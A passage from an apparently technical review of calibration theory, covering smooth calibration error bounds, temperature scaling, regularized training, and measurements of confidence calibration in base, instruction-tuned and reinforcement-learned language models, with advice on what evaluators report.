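The upper bound fails if we simply substitute cross-entropy, because this loss is unbounded. Suppose two inputs are equally common, with true frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9, and a predictor assigns them 0.000001 and 0.999999. The smooth error is about 0.05. Moving the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9 is a gentle change by the definition above, but it lowers the cross-entropy from 1.38 to 0.33. As the original predictions approach 0 and 1, this reduction grows without limit, while the smooth error stays near 0.05.

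The solution is to post-process the logit, t = ln(v/(1 − v)), which a network computes just before its final sigmoid. As a function of t, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^t) − yt, and its slope lies between −1 and 1 and changes at a rate of at most ¼. Post-processing replaces t with t + η(t), where η is 1-Lipschitz and has absolute value at most 4. In the example, the logits of about ±13.8 can shrink only to about ±9.8, and the loss falls by just under 0.4. This version also suits neural networks better, since layers added to a network normally go before the sigmoid.

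The matching calibration measure, which Błasiok and colleagues call dual smooth calibration error, lets the bettor see the logit instead of the prediction. The bet stays between −1 and 1 and changes at most a quarter as fast as the logit. Writing g for the function that gives the logit, and marking the two new quantities with a star, the bounds are

$$2\,\mathrm{smCE}^{*}(g)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}^{*}(g) \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{smCE}^{*}(g), \qquad \mathrm{smCE}(f) \le \mathrm{smCE}^{*}(g).$$

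In the example, the dual error is just under 0.1, so the upper bound is nearly tight. If the cross-entropy gap is at most 0.0002, the ordinary smooth error is guaranteed to be at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for any proper loss that is smooth enough when written in terms of its own version of the logit.

All these results are for yes-or-no labels. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) have since proved an equivalence between calibration and this kind of local optimality for any number of classes.

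### What temperature scaling guarantees

Post-processing is also the standard way to fix a miscalibrated network. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out data. Setting T above 1 moves all predictions towards 0.5, and setting it below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) explains that when scaling lowers cross-entropy over the whole population, the entire reduction comes from lower calibration error. Calibration error here means the part of the loss that the best unrestricted post-processing could remove, as in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025). Scaling is reversible, so it doesn't change the loss that remains after the best post-processing, and any reduction must come from the removable part.

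Temperature scaling can still leave a model miscalibrated. After fitting, no further rescaling can lower the loss, but some other gentle post-processing might, and the theorem guarantees calibration only when none can. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at the best temperature, the average cross-entropy on the held-out data equals the average entropy of the scaled probabilities. This equation constrains only averages, whereas calibration requires predicted probabilities to match outcome frequencies at every predicted value.

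Satisfying one equation may do little to improve calibration. Suppose the forecast is always 0.5 for an event of frequency 0.7. The logit of 0.5 is 0, so temperature scaling, which divides the logit by T, leaves the forecast unchanged and the smooth error stays at 0.2. Platt scaling, which also adds an intercept, would fix this forecast. But it changes nothing on the staircase data, because training has already chosen the best slope and intercept.

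Temperature scaling can also work poorly when there are many classes. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies classes that overlap in pairs, so that the correct prediction in an overlap is 50% for each of two classes. A network that fits its training data closely is often confident in just one of them, and raising the temperature spreads the probability over all the classes instead of just those two. With many classes and substantial overlap, even a temperature chosen using the true probabilities does asymptotically no better than a uniform guess. However, the paper measures error against the true probabilities, which is a stricter standard than calibration.

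Richer families of post-processing give stronger guarantees. Isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing function, so with enough data it would recover the staircase. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proved that the standard algorithm for isotonic regression competes with the best non-decreasing post-processing for every bounded proper loss at once. It needs more data, and scikit-learn suggests roughly 1,000 cases or more. But flexibility alone isn't enough, since *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) found in nearly 2,000 experiments that smooth calibration functions outperformed methods based on binning.

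### Building the condition into training

A separate repair step is unnecessary if the training family already contains the post-processed versions of its members. Structural risk minimization makes this precise. It gives each predictor a complexity μ(f), such as the depth of a network, and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr] + \lambda\,\mu(f).$$

If post-processing any member of the family with a function in K gives another member whose complexity is at most 1 higher, then the minimizer of the loss plus λ times complexity has a post-processing gap of at most λ, and so a smooth error of at most √λ. This is because post-processing the minimizer adds at most λ to the penalty, so if it lowered the loss by more than λ, the total would fall below its minimum, which is impossible. With λ = 0.0001, the smooth error is at most 0.01. Logistic regression doesn't satisfy the assumption,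 because applying a nonlinear function to its logit gives something that is no longer of the form ax + b.

Setting λ = 0 would be ideal if we could minimize the expected loss over the whole population, because it would give perfect smooth calibration. But on a finite training set, a model with no penalty can fit the noise. Post-processing may then easily improve its predictions on new data, even if no post-processing improves them on the training data.

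Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a version for n training cases and a common penalty, λ times the squared norm of the function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the smooth error on the population is at most

$$\sqrt{\lambda + \text{optimization error}} + 6R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the optimization error is how far training stops short of the minimum, and R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence the last term is about 0.012.

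The family must still be closed under post-processing, which is restrictive. Fujisawa and Futami show that functions built from the Laplace kernel meet this condition when the input is a single number, as in recalibration, but not when there are several inputs. Functions built from the Gaussian kernel don't meet it either. In those cases there is still a guarantee, but it improves more slowly with the amount of data. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, instead give conditions under which boosted trees, kernel boosting and two-layer networks reach a small smooth error.

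Błasiok and colleagues also describe a procedure that increases the model's complexity in rounds. It finds the predictor with the lowest loss at a given complexity, then adds enough complexity to include any post-processing of that predictor and minimizes the loss again. It repeats this until a round lowers the loss by less than α. The squared loss starts at 1 or less, so this takes at most 1/α rounds, and the final predictor has a smooth error of at most √α. But every round requires finding the true minimum loss for that complexity, which nobody knows how to guarantee for deep networks. Ordinary training follows gradients from a random start, and Błasiok and colleagues have no proof that it ends at a predictor with a small post-processing gap.

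## Can a deep network's confidence scores be trusted?

The theory described so far covers yes-or-no labels, but deep networks usually choose among many answers. We can still apply the theory by asking only whether the network's answer was right. For example, an image classifier might assign a probability to each of 1,000 classes and answer with the most probable one. The prediction is then that top probability, and the label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A classifier calibrated in this sense is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 80%.

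All the earlier measures then apply, but they ignore the probabilities of the other 999 classes. Requiring those to be calibrated too is a much stronger condition. Nakkiran and colleagues note that even estimating calibration in this stronger sense is computationally intractable when there are many classes.

### Easy gains and the test loss

Błasiok and colleagues give an informal argument for why a well-trained network should be calibrated. If it were poorly calibrated, applying some simple post-processing function to its outputs would noticeably lower its loss. A few extra layers could compute that function, so developers could get a better network by adding those layers and continuing to train. State-of-the-art networks probably can't be improved so easily. The extra layers may not be necessary either, since a simple update to a deep network's existing parameters might have the same effect.

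They call this link to real networks heuristic. Training lowers the loss on the training data, but calibration on new cases depends on whether the test loss could still be easily reduced. Suppose a network is nearly 100% confident on its training images and right on all of them, but on new images it is 99% confident and right only 90% of the time. Lowering its confidence on new images to 90% would reduce the cross-entropy of the right-or-wrong label from 0.47 to 0.33, but this can't be seen from the training loss.

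This could explain why the calibration of neural networks got worse and then improved. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that small neural networks were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that much larger image classifiers were overconfident, and in 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that newer ones were better calibrated. The 2017 generation fitted small datasets perfectly, so training loss and test loss were far apart. Later networks learned from datasets so large that the two losses were nearly the same.

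Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of image classifiers care mostly about classification errors and often keep training while the test loss rises. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises. The explanation fits the history, but the history alone can't confirm it because architectures also changed over those years.

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

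A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens, so the token probabilities don't directly give a confidence in the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample 50 responses to each question, group those with the same meaning, and define the confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, and the label records whether Paris is right.

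Pretraining minimizes next-token cross-entropy, which isn't defined in terms of meanings. But if answers with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by giving less probability, on those questions, to every response in the largest group. By Nakkiran and colleagues' equivalence theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such reweighting lowers its loss.

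To reweight this way, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, so before it writes anything, it must estimate how likely it is to end up at its most common answer. If it has such estimates throughout the response, a small added circuit can do the reweighting. The argument also assumes that ordinary training finds every improvement that is easy to learn, which is a conjecture with only partial theoretical support.

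The theory leads to three predictions:

- Base models, which have had only pretraining, should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Later training on human preferences or rewards can break calibration, because it no longer minimizes a proper loss.
- Chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, can also break it, because the model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

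Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE at a fixed width of 0.05, so the lower distance from calibration can exceed the measured value by at most 0.05.

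Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than others. The results for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the contrast:

| Model and answer style | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
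| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

A calibration error of about 0.95 means the model is almost certain of its answers and almost always wrong. Such low accuracy is surprising for these models, and problems with the answer format may partly explain it.

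The base models were underconfident when they used chain of thought. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it had only a modest majority. If 30 of 50 responses agree on the right answer, the confidence is 60%. That is the probability that a response picked at random is right, but it is too low for the majority answer.

Comparing three related Mistral models helps isolate the effect of the training objective. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless blame instruction tuning in general in the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version, after naming reinforcement learning in the 2025 preprint.

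They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own final answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where this distribution was easy to learn and poor where it was hard, which was mostly with chain of thought. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on GSM8K.

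### Rewards for right answers

Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, given the information a model has, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Under the right-or-wrong reward, that mixture earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while always answering A earns 0.6. The average reward is therefore highest when the model's sampled confidence in A is 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such training can concentrate most of the probability on single outputs.

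Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence during the training of Qwen3-8B. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as binned ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They warn that ordinary ECE can fall during training just because accuracy improves. If confidence stays at 98% while accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, ECE falls from 0.48 to 0.28 even though the confidence scores are no more informative.

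Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) write in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward* that right-or-wrong rewards degrade calibration, but their main results don't show this. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.073 for Llama and from 0.085 to 0.065 for Mistral, and barely changed for Qwen. Higher accuracy explains only part of the drop, since Llama's ECE also fell on a dataset where its accuracy did not improve. But these models were already instruction-tuned, and the new training was a single pass over 10,000 questions. So right-or-wrong rewards can harm calibration, but they don't always do so in a model that has already been tuned.

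One remedy is to subtract a proper loss from the reward. The model states a confidence q, and its reward is r − (q − r)², where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the reward encourages accuracy as well as calibration. Ma and colleagues found that in practice this method improved calibration on the AIME problems but lowered accuracy.

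Their own method applies the right-or-wrong reward only to the reasoning and a calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Across five maths benchmarks, it reduced binned ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

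### Measurements on recent models

Tests of commercial models usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers only confidence measured by sampling, so it doesn't apply to these numbers. Stated confidence can also vary between responses that give the same answer, as Yu and colleagues found in a model trained to state its confidence.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) groups answers by stated confidence. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with 90% to 100% confidence, the top group. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. The margin of error on that accuracy is about 7 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap of nearly 16 points. Fable 5's stated confidence covered more of the scale.

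*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports both ECE and the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on the Brier score at 0.103. Gemini was more accurate (83% against 76%) but had a higher ECE (0.086 against 0.069), though the difference in ECE is within the variation between runs. A human tester had the lowest ECE, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC measures only ranking, so halving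 every stated chance would leave it unchanged but could ruin the calibration.

Newer versions have since replaced most of these models, and scores on different measures aren't comparable. Confidence stated in whole percentages takes at most 101 values, so its ECE is much easier to estimate than that of continuous predictions.

### A small smooth error with every decision wrong

Trusting the two-point predictor already leads to poor results in some decisions, although it is very close to calibrated. The results get worse if we swap its outputs, so that a (label always 0) gets 0.51 and b (label always 1) gets 0.49. The smooth error barely changes, from 0.0049 to 0.0051, but someone who guesses label 1 whenever the prediction is at least ½ goes from always right to always wrong.

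In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) discuss Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, which does detect this. It is the most a user could gain by post-processing the predictions instead of trusting them, across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. The swapped predictor has a loss of 1, the highest possible value. The loss is at most twice the ECE, and the swapped predictor's ECE is 0.51. Hartline and colleagues also print this bound without the factor of 2, but the swapped predictor is a counterexample to that version. Like ECE, the calibration decision loss is hard to estimate from predictions and labels alone.

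Their remedy is the random noise described earlier. Gopalan and colleagues generalized the result in 2026, using noise spread evenly between −σ and σ. With this noise, the expected payoff changes with the prediction at a rate of at most about 1/σ, so miscalibration reduces the expected payoff by at most on the order of the smooth error divided by σ. The noise itself reduces it by on the order of σ, so the best σ is about the square root of the smooth error.

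The guarantee depends on the baseline. In the table, s is the smooth error, and d is the earth mover's distance between the two predictors' distributions of predictions and labels. The bounds hold, up to a constant factor, for every bounded proper loss, and so for every decision problem with bounded payoffs.

| Source | Baseline for the noisy predictions | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hartline and colleagues | Any calibrated predictor within average distance ε of the original, without noise | √ε, with noise of size about √ε |
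| Gopalan and colleagues | Any post-processing of the same noisy predictions | σ + s/σ |
| Gopalan and colleagues | Any calibrated predictor at distance d, without noise | σ + s/σ + d |
| Gopalan and colleagues | Any predictor at distance d, calibrated or not, with the same noise and then any post-processing | σ + (s + d)/σ |

For the swapped predictor, σ is about 0.07, and adding noise reduces the share of wrong decisions from 100% to 57%. This error rate is 0.07 higher than that of the calibrated constant forecast of 0.5, which is wrong half the time, and 0.14 higher than that of the best post-processing of the noisy predictions, which is wrong 43% of the time. Post-processing the original predictions without noise would give no errors, but that is not the benchmark in any of the guarantees.

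Noise also reduces the share of correct decisions by the unswapped predictor from 100% to 57%, because smooth error hardly distinguishes the two predictors. Hartline and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the predictions can guarantee an excess below √ε/2 relative to a nearby calibrated predictor. Noise is unnecessary if the gap between the prediction and the true frequency changes no faster than the prediction. A small distance from calibration then guarantees a fairly small ECE, and so a small decision loss.

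### What an average leaves out

Smooth error is an average, so errors on a small group barely affect it. A risk score that is 0.3 too low for 5% of patients and calibrated for everyone else has a smooth error of at most 0.015. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a language model can be calibrated on several datasets at once if it can easily classify questions by dataset. This is a form of multicalibration, but their argument doesn't cover groups that are hard to identify.

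A calibration measurement also applies only to data similar to the test data. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data. They expect it to fail, for example, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

A calibrated score can also be uninformative, like the constant rain forecast. If a model's confidence is 76% on every question, the score can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

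### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should say how they obtained the confidence scores (by asking the model for a number, using token probabilities or sampling), which questions they used and how they graded the answers. The grading method can change the conclusion. Yu and colleagues found that right-or-wrong rewards lowered Llama's average ECE when a language model judged the answers, but raised it from 0.142 to 0.159 when they judged answers by word overlap.

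Smooth calibration error or SmoothECE is a better main measure of calibration than binned ECE, and should be reported with the sample size and a margin of error. Evaluators who prefer bins should add the average bin width to the binned ECE. They can also fit a recalibration function on separate data and report how much it lowers the test loss, since a clear drop shows that the original scores were miscalibrated. Calibrated scores can still be uninformative, so evaluators should report accuracy and AUROC too.

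The evaluator should repeat these measurements for each important subgroup and on data from the setting where people will use the model. If users will act at a known threshold, the report should also give the loss from decisions at that threshold. For the swapped predictor, a few dozen labelled cases would be enough to show that every decision at a threshold of ½ is wrong.
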